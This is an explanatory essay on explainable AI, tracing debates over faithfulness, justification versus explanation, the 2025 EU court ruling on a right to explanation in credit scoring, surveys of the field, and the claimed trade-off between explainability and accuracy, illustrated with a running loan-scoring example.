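# Explanations that connect an AI system's input to its output, and what they cost in performance

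## What it means for an explanation to connect an input to an output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular result. A bank customer may want to know why a computer turned down a loan application, and a doctor may want to know why a program rated one patient as high-risk and another as safe. The most accurate systems are often the hardest to understand, and since two surveys mapped the field in 2018, researchers have argued about whether they can make these systems easier to understand without making them worse.

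A *model* is a procedure, usually one that a computer has derived from examples, that takes information about a case and returns a result. The information is the *input*, and each item in it, such as an income or a blood pressure, is a *feature*. The result is the *output*, such as a score, a category or a piece of text. *Performance* is how well a model does its task on data that was not used to build it. Researchers often measure it by *accuracy*, the share of cases the model gets right, or by *AUC*, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

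A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot see or follow the path from its input to its output. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) lists three causes, borrowed from the sociologist Jenna Burrell: the owner may keep the system secret, the person may be unable to read code, or the mathematics may run at a scale that does not match human reasoning. People call a model a *black box* when the cause is secrecy or complexity. Better explanations can help when the system is too complex or the person cannot read code. Secrecy is a different kind of problem, which courts have had to deal with.

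The last basic term is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did. A clear and persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful.

### Four kinds of system and one loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the applicant has been in work for a long time and 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with neither advantage scores 10, one with only long employment scores 20, one with only a high income scores 30, and one with both scores 70. Without the last term, the applicant with both would score 40 and be refused. So the true reason for the approval is the combination of high income and long employment.

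In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) distinguish four kinds of AI system. They had counted words like "explain" and "interpret" in ten years of conference proceedings and found that researchers sometimes used them for how a whole system works and sometimes for how it handled one input. Their scheme is an attempt to clear up this ambiguity.

In an *opaque* system, the user either cannot see the mechanism that maps inputs to outputs or gains no insight from seeing it. Our applicant learns only that the bank approved the loan, and perhaps that the score was 70.

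In an *interpretable* system, a user with the right training can study and understand the mathematics that maps inputs to outputs. The applicant gets the formula and can fill it in: 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70. This calculation fully describes the decision, but many applicants would not notice that the first three terms add up to 40, ten short of the threshold.

A *comprehensible* system outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its result, and the user works out from them how the input relates to the output. The system's inner workings may stay entirely hidden. Here the applicant would see "approved" next to two labels, "high income" and "long employment". The labels are correct, but the applicant couldn't tell from them that both conditions were necessary. For all the applicant knows, the income alone was enough, or either condition would have been.

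In 2017, the *truly explainable* system was more of a proposal than a product. A reasoning program would combine the symbols with knowledge about the subject and deduce an explanation that people don't have to complete themselves. The applicant would read that the bank approved the loan because they had both a high income and long employment, and that it would have refused if either had been missing.

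Doran and colleagues think that most work in the field stops too early. Interpretable and comprehensible systems, they write, "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". The user still has to supply the *line of reasoning*, a chain of steps from features of the input to the output, in terms a person understands. They consider this dangerous because two analysts with different background knowledge may supply different chains for the same decision, as in the three stories about the loan.

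They use a doctor to illustrate how the middle two kinds differ. Most people, they suggest, see a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When talking to a patient, the doctor resembles a comprehensible system, naming a few high-level findings without explaining how the tests work. With colleagues, the same doctor can outline the technical reasoning that leads from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and they can check it much as an analyst checks the weights in a model. Which explanation is better depends on the listener and what the listener needs. A doctor may also reasonably give an incomplete explanation, building on a patient's rough ideas about the body or leaving out a frightening detail that has no bearing on the treatment.

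The example hides a gap in the scheme. A doctor who simplifies for a patient normally knows the fuller explanation, whereas a reasoning program attached to an opaque model has only the symbols, the decision and some general knowledge about lending. It could easily deduce from these that the bank approved the loan because the applicant had a high income and high earners tend to repay. That explanation would be readable but false as an account of the formula. Doran and colleagues want a line of reasoning about the model's own decision process, but the design they sketch contains no check that the applicant would get one.

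### Reasons that produced a decision and reasons that justify it

A faithful explanation gives the reasons that produced a decision. A person may also want to know whether the decision was a good one, and the two questions are easy to confuse. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying that stopping was lawful and safe is a justification, but it doesn't explain how the car's software got from its input to the decision to brake.

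Philosophers have long distinguished a *motivating* reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a *normative* or *justifying* reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the service will test it and notify him. That motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor and put nobody at risk.

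The three authors acknowledge that software does not have motives as John does. The nearest counterpart is whatever in the input and the computation produced the output. For the approved loan, that is the combination of high income and long employment. A justifying reason would be something like evidence that people with high, steady earnings nearly always repay.

Babic and colleagues use the distinction to argue that justification can serve the purpose people want explanation to serve. Someone who asks for an explanation expects motivating reasons, and the usual tools for black boxes cannot supply them. These tools give *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces for a finished model without changing it. A well-known tool called LIME takes a single decision, such as refusing a loan to a man named Steve, and fits a simple linear model that would also have refused him. The bank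 then reports the simple model's weights as though they were the bank's reasons. The weights would be different for another applicant, Stacey, because a linear model can approximate a curved one only near a single point, so Steve gets a rationalization. Models simple enough to read directly would avoid this problem, and Babic and colleagues favour them where they work, but doubt that they can handle images, text or full medical records. They therefore turn to justification, and conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

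Much of the support comes from comparisons. People trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind it, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not what actually led the trial judge to the decision. Tom, a patient far down the queue for a kidney, would gain nothing from a linear approximation of the ranking model. He needs a morally acceptable justification for the ranking, based on need and the chance of success and not on race. In the paper's extreme case, White patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health fill the first 50 places, and Black patients aged 21 to 30 and in good health fill the next 50. People can see that this ranking needs defending without examining how the model works.

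Much of this is right. People can reasonably trust things they cannot explain, and Tom's complaint is a moral one. But the paper's own examples partly support the other side.

One argument that understanding does not guarantee trust uses an imagined organ-allocation algorithm that weighs all the proper factors but then reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this would trust the algorithm less, but they would know about the car only because they could read the algorithm. With a black box, the hospital could have plausibly justified each ranking by need and prognosis, and an auditor would have found the flaw only by thinking to sort patients by car. The comparison with the appeals judge is also weakened by a footnote accepting that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would be relevant, since a bribe is a motivating reason. The two cases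 also differ because the trial judge wrote an opinion for others to test, whereas someone else has to write one for a black box afterward.

In another case from Babic and colleagues, a health service treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused. They think whether the rule is justified depends on why this happened. White patients may have been sicker, or the measure may have missed sickness in Black patients. An auditor could settle some of this from medical outcomes without looking inside the model. But it is still a question about how the system got from its input to its output, and the rule can't be justified until it is answered. Two years earlier, however, Savulescu had co-written *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024), which argues that a medical decision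 is justifiable to a patient only if it is compatible with the patient's values, and counts the lack of such justifiability among the problems of black-box AI.

A bank can justify refusing a loan without explaining how the applicant's details led to the score. Suppose an applicant with a high income and a short work history scores 30 points and is refused. The bank may have excellent grounds for caution about people who have only just started work, but those grounds do not show that long employment would have raised the score to 70, or that a still higher income would have changed nothing. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) name four goods that people hope to get from transparency: fair procedure, trustworthiness, the ability to contest a decision and the ability to plan around it. They argue that justifiability serves these goals better. That is at least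 arguable for fair procedure, but hard to believe for planning, because the refused applicant needs to know what would raise the score.

There is also a political argument for explanation, that society owes people reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. Da Silva, writing about medical AI, thinks this argument fails because its most plausible version demands only reasons why a society permits the AI, which doesn't support making the AI explainable. He may be right about a hospital's choice of a diagnostic tool. His objection seems less convincing when a company has refused a person based on her data and the law allows her to contest the refusal.

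### Whether a false account can explain

Another objection is that no simplified account can tell a person what produced a black box's output, because every simplified account is false. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez starts from a condition that philosophers of science commonly place on explanations, that whatever does the explaining must be true. A surrogate model, which is a simple model built to imitate a complicated one, cannot meet this condition. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Rudin reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original.

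Giving someone the original model does not help much either. In a linear model each input has a separate effect, but in a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple connected units, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. This is true to a small extent even of the loan formula, where long employment adds 10 points for a low earner and 40 for a high earner. Anyone can work that out with two features, but a list of millions of weights does not give anyone a line of reasoning from the features to the output.

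Páez adds that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, since many sets of weights would predict equally well. This argument is weaker. The training data may not single out one set, but the engineers who run a network have its weights on file and can read them, though they have difficulty interpreting them.

Páez concludes that XAI should give up the word "explanation" and aim at understanding, which people can get from accounts that are not strictly true. On this view, understanding a system means being able to use what one knows about it to predict what would have happened if things had been different, to repair the system, or even to game it. A surrogate only has to be "true enough" for that, a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, since researchers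 routinely put deliberate distortions, or idealizations, into their theories and models. The task is to distinguish these idealizations from explanations that deceive.

Suppose someone replaces the bank's loan formula with 10 + 20a + 20b. This is an *additive model*, meaning its output is a sum of separate terms, here with one feature in each. The four scores become 10, 30, 30 and 50 instead of 10, 30, 20 and 70, so two of them are wrong. No additive formula could get all four right, because the scores for "neither" and "both" would have to add up to the same total as the scores for the two applicants with one advantage each. In the bank's formula, those totals are 80 and 50. Yet with the threshold at 50, the simple formula approves and refuses the same people as the bank's formula. A customer who learned it would predict every decision correctly. Researchers call this kind of success *simulatability*,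 and by Páez's standard the customer understands the bank's decisions.

The simplification works only up to a point. If the bank lowered its threshold to 25, the same customer would expect it to approve a loan for someone with long employment alone, and the bank would refuse. Whoever gives out the simplified formula has to know which questions it suits and which it would mislead people about. The two wrong scores only make the formula shorter. The customer predicts the bank's decisions well because the formula is right about those decisions.

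Besold and Uckelman had reached a similar position by asking what people want when they ask why. The algorithm's "no" is a reason for refusing a loan in the same way that "because I said so" is a reason a child cannot have more candy. Such a reason explains nothing because it gives no insight. To count as an explanation, a reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a better-informed way, and be at least close to the truth. They also require that the hearer feel satisfied, which is a worrying condition on its own because a pleasing fiction would meet it. They leave open how close to the truth an explanation must be.

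Páez's test of use gives part of an answer, because experimenters can run it. Some methods have done poorly on it so far. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez cites, people who saw only what-if statements about a system's advice were no better than people who saw no explanation at naming the factor that had decided the advice or at predicting the advice in new situations. People who saw rules were better at naming the factor but no better at predicting the advice.

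### The standard in European law

What-if statements have since gained some legal weight. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Gyevnar and colleagues reported in 2023 that there was no case law on the point. The leading case is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

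An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough to pay for it. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court later responsible for enforcing her rights, the information she received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit standing. That information contradicted the refusal, so it could hardly describe what had produced it. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data were treated as the same. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law requires.

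The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in reaching the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The Court derived this duty from the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without understanding the reasons for the decision. Merely sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company is not excused because its system is complicated. For credit profiles like CK's, the Court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If CK's real profile differed from the "equal weighting" result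 she had received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the real one.

The judgment requires that the person can understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of the same day, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release does not bind the Court, but it is difficult to see how anyone could describe the procedure actually applied without saying how the data were used.

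The phrase "actually applied" is a legal demand for faithfulness, so a company cannot answer a request like CK's just by showing that the refusal was reasonable or by providing the formula. The Court wants something close to the fourth kind of system in Doran and colleagues' scheme, which gives a finished line of reasoning, with the added condition that the reasoning be true. For the loan, "we approved you because you have both a high income and long employment, and we would have refused you with only one" would probably pass.

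The Court's what-if suggestion can produce explanations that are true but misleading. An applicant with neither advantage scores 10. The bank could truthfully write that a high income would not have changed the decision, and that long employment would not have changed it either. The applicant would conclude that the case was hopeless, even though the two changes together would have brought 70 points and a loan.

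Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, worry that if only the scoring company can generate the what-if statements, it can pick those that show its decisions in the best light, and neither consumers nor outside observers can easily tell. They want a neutral body, arguably a public one, to examine the model directly and produce standard explanations on request. They also complain that the Court denied consumers access to the formula. This slightly overstates the ruling, since the Court said only that the formula is not enough. The judgment partly meets their concerns about secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, and Austria may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

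The judgment does not require the authority to write the explanation. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation she receives is accurate. To make that check possible, its expert had wanted her to have a list of the scores the company had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after her own. The Court's ruling contains no such requirement.

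## How Abdul and colleagues mapped research on explanation in 2018

The judgment in CK's case requires an explanation that an ordinary phone customer can understand. Seven years earlier, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), a team of five in Singapore and Denmark, had complained that people who build explanation methods rarely checked whether ordinary people could understand the explanations. They based this complaint on a map of about 12,700 papers and addressed their paper, *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, to their own field, human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers.

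### How they built the map

Abdul and colleagues chose 104 papers from their own knowledge and found another 261 by searching Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for keywords such as "interpretable", "black box", "scrutable" and "counterfactuals". Some keywords have unrelated meanings in other fields. In computer networking, for instance, "transparency" can mean hiding from users where a file is stored. Removing such papers cut the total from 365 to 289, the *core papers*. The team also went back to this set whenever a topic they expected, such as the psychology of explanation, was missing.

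They then used Google Scholar to gather 12,412 papers that cite the core papers. A later paper *co-cites* two core papers when it cites both, and two core papers that many later papers co-cite probably belong to the same line of research. A layout program placed such papers close together and others farther apart. Abdul and colleagues drew boundaries by eye around 28 sizeable clusters in the resulting picture. As a check, they ran an algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It found 33 clusters, and the five extra ones all fell within clusters they had already drawn.

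They sorted the clusters into nine communities:

- early artificial intelligence
- intelligent systems, agents and user interfaces
- ambient intelligence, meaning systems that sense their surroundings
- interaction design and the learnability of software
- interpretable machine learning
- algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency
- causality
- psychological theories of explanation
- education and tutoring software

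Co-citation measures which papers researchers cite together. Two papers could describe nearly the same method and still appear far apart on the map because nobody cites both. Co-citation is therefore a good way to find researchers who ignore each other's work, but a poor guide to what the papers contain.

To find out what the communities were writing about, the team used *topic modelling*, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to appear in the same documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with different probabilities. "Sensor", "home" and "activity" might have high probabilities in one topic, and "bias", "law" and "discrimination" in another. Researchers have to choose the number of topics and name them. Abdul and colleagues read the 30 most probable words in each topic and agreed on a label.

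They applied the method to 6,597 abstracts of citing papers and to 10,891 paragraphs in which those papers cite a core paper. The abstracts show what the citing papers are about, and the paragraphs give some idea of why they cite the core paper. The team labelled the 289 core abstracts by hand. It lost nearly half of the citing papers at this stage, because its software could not download them or they were not in English.

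### What the map showed

The first programs with built-in explanations were the *expert systems* of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied if-then rules, often to medical decisions. They influenced later research on explaining intelligent systems, but the recent work on interpretable machine learning was poorly connected to that research. On the map, even mid-2000s methods for explaining *classifiers*, models that sort cases into categories, were closer to expert systems than to their successors.

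Abdul and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the old methods may be obsolete, the new ones may address different problems, or the new researchers may have neglected earlier work. Co-citation data can't show which is right. Neglect would be a loss, because an expert system can list the rules it applied, in order, from a patient's symptoms to the diagnosis, which is close to the line of reasoning that Doran and colleagues found missing from newer systems. A neural network has no such list, so some of the old methods may not carry over. But a separate group of researchers had been trying to extract rules from neural networks since the 1990s and was still publishing, and the map showed that group as isolated too.

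Interpretable machine learning also seemed to make little use of psychologists' research on the types of explanation and how explanations help people learn and reason. Interaction design, which is part of HCI, seemed to make little use of it either. Abdul and colleagues call this curious, since HCI prides itself on borrowing from other fields.

The two sides differed in how they tested their work. Researchers on intelligent and *context-aware* systems, which use sensors to work out what people are doing, strongly emphasized testing explanations with real users. Researchers on interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness seemed to validate their methods mainly on commonly available datasets. Testing on a dataset can help show that an explanation matches the model, but not that someone refused a loan understood it.

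The survey also describes a shift from individual trust to public accountability. Earlier researchers wanted individual users to trust a recommender or a smart home, while later fairness researchers asked whether society could hold the algorithms used in lending, bail and journalism to account. This may be a new community forming alongside the others rather than a shift, since the survey describes interpretable machine learning as equally new and still aimed at the individual user. CK's case needed both kinds of research, because she wanted to understand her own score and to make a company answer for it.

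Finally, most explanations from explainable AI were static. The system delivered one message, and the user could not question it.

### What the authors proposed

Abdul and colleagues wanted HCI researchers to build *interactive explanations*, which let people explore a system's behaviour. These could help the loan applicant who has neither a high income nor long employment, because true what-if statements about one change at a time would mislead them. With a switch for each on a screen, the applicant could turn on both, see the score jump to 70, and learn that the combination matters. Two switches give only four cases, but thirty would give more than a billion, and most people would then need some guidance on where to look.

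Abdul and colleagues also proposed ways to bring the separate communities together. They urged HCI researchers, who had mostly studied explanations of fairly simple models, to use real data and the more complex models that machine learning researchers were building. They also recommended drawing on causal theories, the psychology of explanation and research into how people learn software, and then testing the resulting interfaces with people. They warned that the reason a system fails sometimes lies outside it. For example, a perfect account of a thermostat's software will not help much if the thermostat misbehaves because someone has put a lamp next to the sensor.

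Three of the five soon followed their own advice. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) built a framework on theories of how people reason and where their thinking goes wrong. Working with clinicians, they used it to design an explainable diagnostic tool for intensive care.

### What the survey can and cannot support

Abdul and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their hand-picked papers may have biased the map, and they had not yet analysed theories of explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. They filtered out rarer topics, including the need to explain smart thermostats, to keep the pictures readable. They also assumed that a paragraph citing a core paper is about that paper, although other researchers have found that citations in HCI conference papers are often superficial.

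The first weakness is probably the most serious, because a team that adds papers whenever an expected topic is missing will find the topics it expected. This matters less for the distances between clusters, which depend on thousands of other authors. The team also added papers on animation and projectors that it believed would be relevant, and these ended up far from the centre, so the results could at least differ from what the team expected.

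A citation map is good evidence that two groups of researchers seldom cite the same work, but weaker evidence about how they test their methods. Abdul and colleagues based their remark about datasets on topic labels, sample papers and their own expertise, and they did not report how many papers tested explanations with people.

Writers sometimes cite the survey for the idea that an explanation links a system's input to its output. Abdul and colleagues write that algorithms should be able to explain how they arrive at their decisions. They also quote with approval a 2001 proposal by Bellotti and Edwards that context-aware systems should let users know what information they have, where it came from and what they are using it for, which is a fair description of a link from input to output. But Abdul and colleagues do not define a line of reasoning, as Doran and colleagues do. They also do not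 compare the performance of explainable and opaque models, so the survey provides no evidence on whether explanation reduces accuracy.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Counts by other researchers show that Abdul and colleagues' complaint was fair when they made it. In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found no tests with people in 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists only five papers with user studies from 2012 to 2017. The number rose from six in 2018 to 19 in 2019, 46 in 2020 and 84 in 2021.

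However, the whole field was growing at the same time, and the share of papers with user studies hardly changed. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Overall, 22% included a user study, and the yearly figure stayed at around 20%. A third offered only anecdotes, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the subject, or about one in twenty of all the papers.

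The most recent count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is lower. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 11% claimed to include a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The lower figure doesn't prove that testing with people has declined since 2020, because Nauta and colleagues covered different conferences and counted only papers with new methods. When Moshkovitz and colleagues put the same questions to smaller sets of papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, 19% and 20% claimed to include a user study.

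The language model's answers also need some caution. The team checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 88%. The 12% error rate is about as large as the share they were trying to measure, and 25 answers spread over 20 questions give almost no information about the model's accuracy on the question about user studies. Still, the measured share was close to 11% at all three conferences.

A much smaller figure, 0.7%, has attracted more attention and comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers from Scopus, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested tests with people, and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 had tested their explanations with people, 109 had not and 16 were off topic. The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254. Suh told MIT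 Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

This figure is best read as a minimum. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list. An abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 nurses" would have counted as having no test, and the team did not read the 18,001 papers that the search excluded. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. If all 607 were among the same 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3%.

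Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. This reply is good enough to save their main point. But the papers in their search include some in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries, where a test with lay users would serve little purpose. The team believes such papers are a small minority but has not counted them. For papers at leading AI conferences, between one in ten and one in five is a better estimate of the share that tested their methods with people than one in 140.

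By any of these counts, most researchers who publish an explanation method do not find out whether people can use it. Abdul and colleagues were right about that, and the divide they described seems to have lasted. Moshkovitz and colleagues left HCI conferences out of their count and note that user studies are more common there. They also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had worked with explanation methods, and 44% reported difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Only four had used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct.

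### What the later surveys found about psychology and interaction

Only some of the other complaints have been addressed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, traced the references of 97 papers with user studies from HCI and AI conferences. These papers were the most likely to draw on psychology, but they seldom did, and they cited far more work on algorithms than on human cognition. The gap that Abdul and colleagues saw in 2018 therefore persisted even among researchers who already tested with people.

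Interactive explanations have made more progress. The design of such interfaces now has its own reviews, including *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025). Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report that most explanations are still static but that researchers are increasingly exploring interactive ones. About 18% of the machine learning papers counted by Moshkovitz and colleagues claimed to study interactive explanations. Fewer claimed to have tested anything on users, so some of the interactive explanations were apparently not tested on users.

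### Whether a test with people is a good test

A count of user studies doesn't reflect their quality, and many are poor. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

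Pičulin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their larger set of studies. Most had no baseline for comparison or no *placebo explanation*, a text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. Without a placebo, a researcher can't tell whether people benefited from what the explanation told them or just from being given one. Haag (2026) notes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* that findings on whether explanations improve people's decisions remain inconsistent. Weak study designs may be one reason for this.

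Nauta and colleagues collect arguments from researchers who object to relying on users at all. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match what they already believe, so they may favor a method that tidies up a model's strange reasoning over one that reports it faithfully. An explanation that looks wrong to a user may be an accurate account of a bad model. Results from user studies are also hard to replicate, and the online platforms that supply participants often pay them badly. Automated measures avoid these problems and cost less.

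These are good reasons not to use people's approval as evidence of faithfulness. But they don't justify leaving out tests with people, because a faithful explanation that nobody can follow is of little use to someone like CK. Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose 2017 scheme many of these surveys use, sensibly suggest that automated measures are most appropriate once tests with people have shown that the general type of explanation is understandable. Judging by the figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine learning researchers often use automated measures without testing explanations with people.

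Whether a study detects a false explanation can depend on what the researcher asks people to do. Suppose the bank tells an approved applicant, falsely, that a high income was enough to get the loan. The applicant may well rate this explanation as clear and convincing. But if asked what the bank would decide for a high earner who has just started work, the applicant will wrongly predict an approval.

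## Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey and the dispute over the trade-off

Unlike Abdul and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada (2018) asked whether a system has to become less accurate before people can understand it. In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, they reviewed 381 papers on explainable AI and described the drawbacks of the various methods. They largely accepted the *explainability-performance trade-off*, the claim that making a model easier to explain makes it perform worse, and that making it perform better makes it harder to explain. Within months, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. Her paper appeared in a journal in 2019, and researchers are still arguing about it.

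Adadi and Berrada searched six databases and preprints for papers from 2004 to 2018 that combined a word such as "interpretable" or "black box" with a term such as "classifier" or "deep learning". They then followed those papers' references and citations, and mostly discussed frequently cited papers. This is a good way to learn what people in the field believed about the trade-off and how they worked around it, but it doesn't measure the trade-off because the survey did not compare the accuracy of any models.

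### When an explanation is worth having

The survey lists four overlapping reasons for wanting explanations. People want to justify a result, especially a surprising one, and to defend it as fair or lawful. They want to control a system, since someone who understands its behaviour can find unknown flaws and correct errors quickly. They want to improve it, and a user who knows why it produced an output has some idea of how to make it better. They also hope to discover new things from it. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go far better than people do, and players would like to learn its strategies. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* later used the same reasons to illustrate how engineers think about explanation, as opposed to how the people who deploy or govern AI systems think about it.

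How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Justification may require the least faithfulness, since Adadi and Berrada write that people who ask for an explanation usually want reasons for one outcome, not an account of the system's inner workings. But an engineer who debugs a model using a false account of it will probably fix the wrong thing, and a Go player who studies a made-up strategy will probably lose.

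Adadi and Berrada argue that an AI system needs more explanation the more opaque its complex algorithm makes it and the more serious its mistakes are. A program that chooses advertisements needs little explanation because its mistakes do almost no harm. A wrong diagnosis from an AI system can injure a patient and discourage hospitals from using such systems.

The point about opacity does not account for secrecy. On this view, the bank's loan formula is so simple that it hardly needs explaining, but a refused applicant who has never seen it knows as little about the decision as if a neural network had made it. The point about mistakes is sensible, but people want both explanations and accuracy most where mistakes are serious. If explanations do reduce accuracy, the reduction will do the most harm where explanations are most needed.

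Some people doubt that AI systems need to be explainable at all. In a 2017 talk in Sydney, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said psychologists had found that when people are asked to explain their decisions, they produce an explanation after the fact that may not be the true one. Computerworld reported the talk in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Adadi and Berrada cite his suggestion that one can judge an AI system's credibility by watching its outputs over time, and conclude that explainability is important but not always necessary. In the Simply Statistics blog post *The Machines Learn But We Don’t* (2017), a statistician who was amazed by the article accepts Norvig's claim about people.

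Norvig is right that people's explanations are unreliable, but that is a reason to check explanations rather than do without them. Watching a system's outputs shows how often it is right under the conditions observed. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine used. Such a network could perform well for years and then fail when the hospital bought new machines. Norvig's test also doesn't help someone like CK, the Austrian phone customer, who had one decision to contest and no series of outputs to watch.

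### Moving the loss from the model to the explanation

Adadi and Berrada describe two main ways to get an explanation. In the first, a developer builds an interpretable model from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules or a scoring sheet with a few whole-number points. The model itself is the explanation, so the explanation is exact. But the simple form restricts what the model can learn, and Adadi and Berrada say balancing accuracy against interpretability is a common obstacle to this approach.

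The other way is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, but the explanation may be less exact. Adadi and Berrada warn that there is no theoretical guarantee that a simple surrogate model represents the complicated one it imitates. They think methods designed for one type of model are more exact, but these limit the developer to that type. Methods that work on any model are more convenient and more popular, but they lose some precision because they rely on surrogates. Du, Liu and Hu, in *Techniques for Interpretable ML*, also treat the choice between building an interpretable model and explaining a finished one as a trade-off.

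A post hoc method therefore moves the loss from the model to the explanation. In the loan example, the simpler formula, 10 + 20a + 20b, gets two of the bank's four scores wrong. If the bank switches to that formula, it will misjudge two kinds of applicant, but it can tell all four exactly how it reached their scores. If it keeps its own formula and offers the simpler one as an explanation, all the scores will be right, but two of the explanations will be wrong. The errors are the same size, but they now mislead applicants about how the bank scored them.

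The second kind of error is easier to overlook because developers routinely report a model's accuracy, but only slightly more than half of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted even claimed to test faithfulness. An inexact explanation may not bother a bank that only wants to justify its decisions, but it should matter a great deal to an engineer looking for a fault.

### DARPA's attempt to keep both

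Many researchers hoped to avoid any loss of performance. The best-known attempt came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to possible applicants that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the programme began in May 2017. Eleven teams worked on explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. The intended users included intelligence analysts who have to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue.

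In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say the programme aims to create techniques that "produce more explainable models, while maintaining a high level of learning performance". The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) specifies that performance here means prediction accuracy. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the programme's teams, similarly describe its fundamental goal as opening the black box "while not sacrificing performance".

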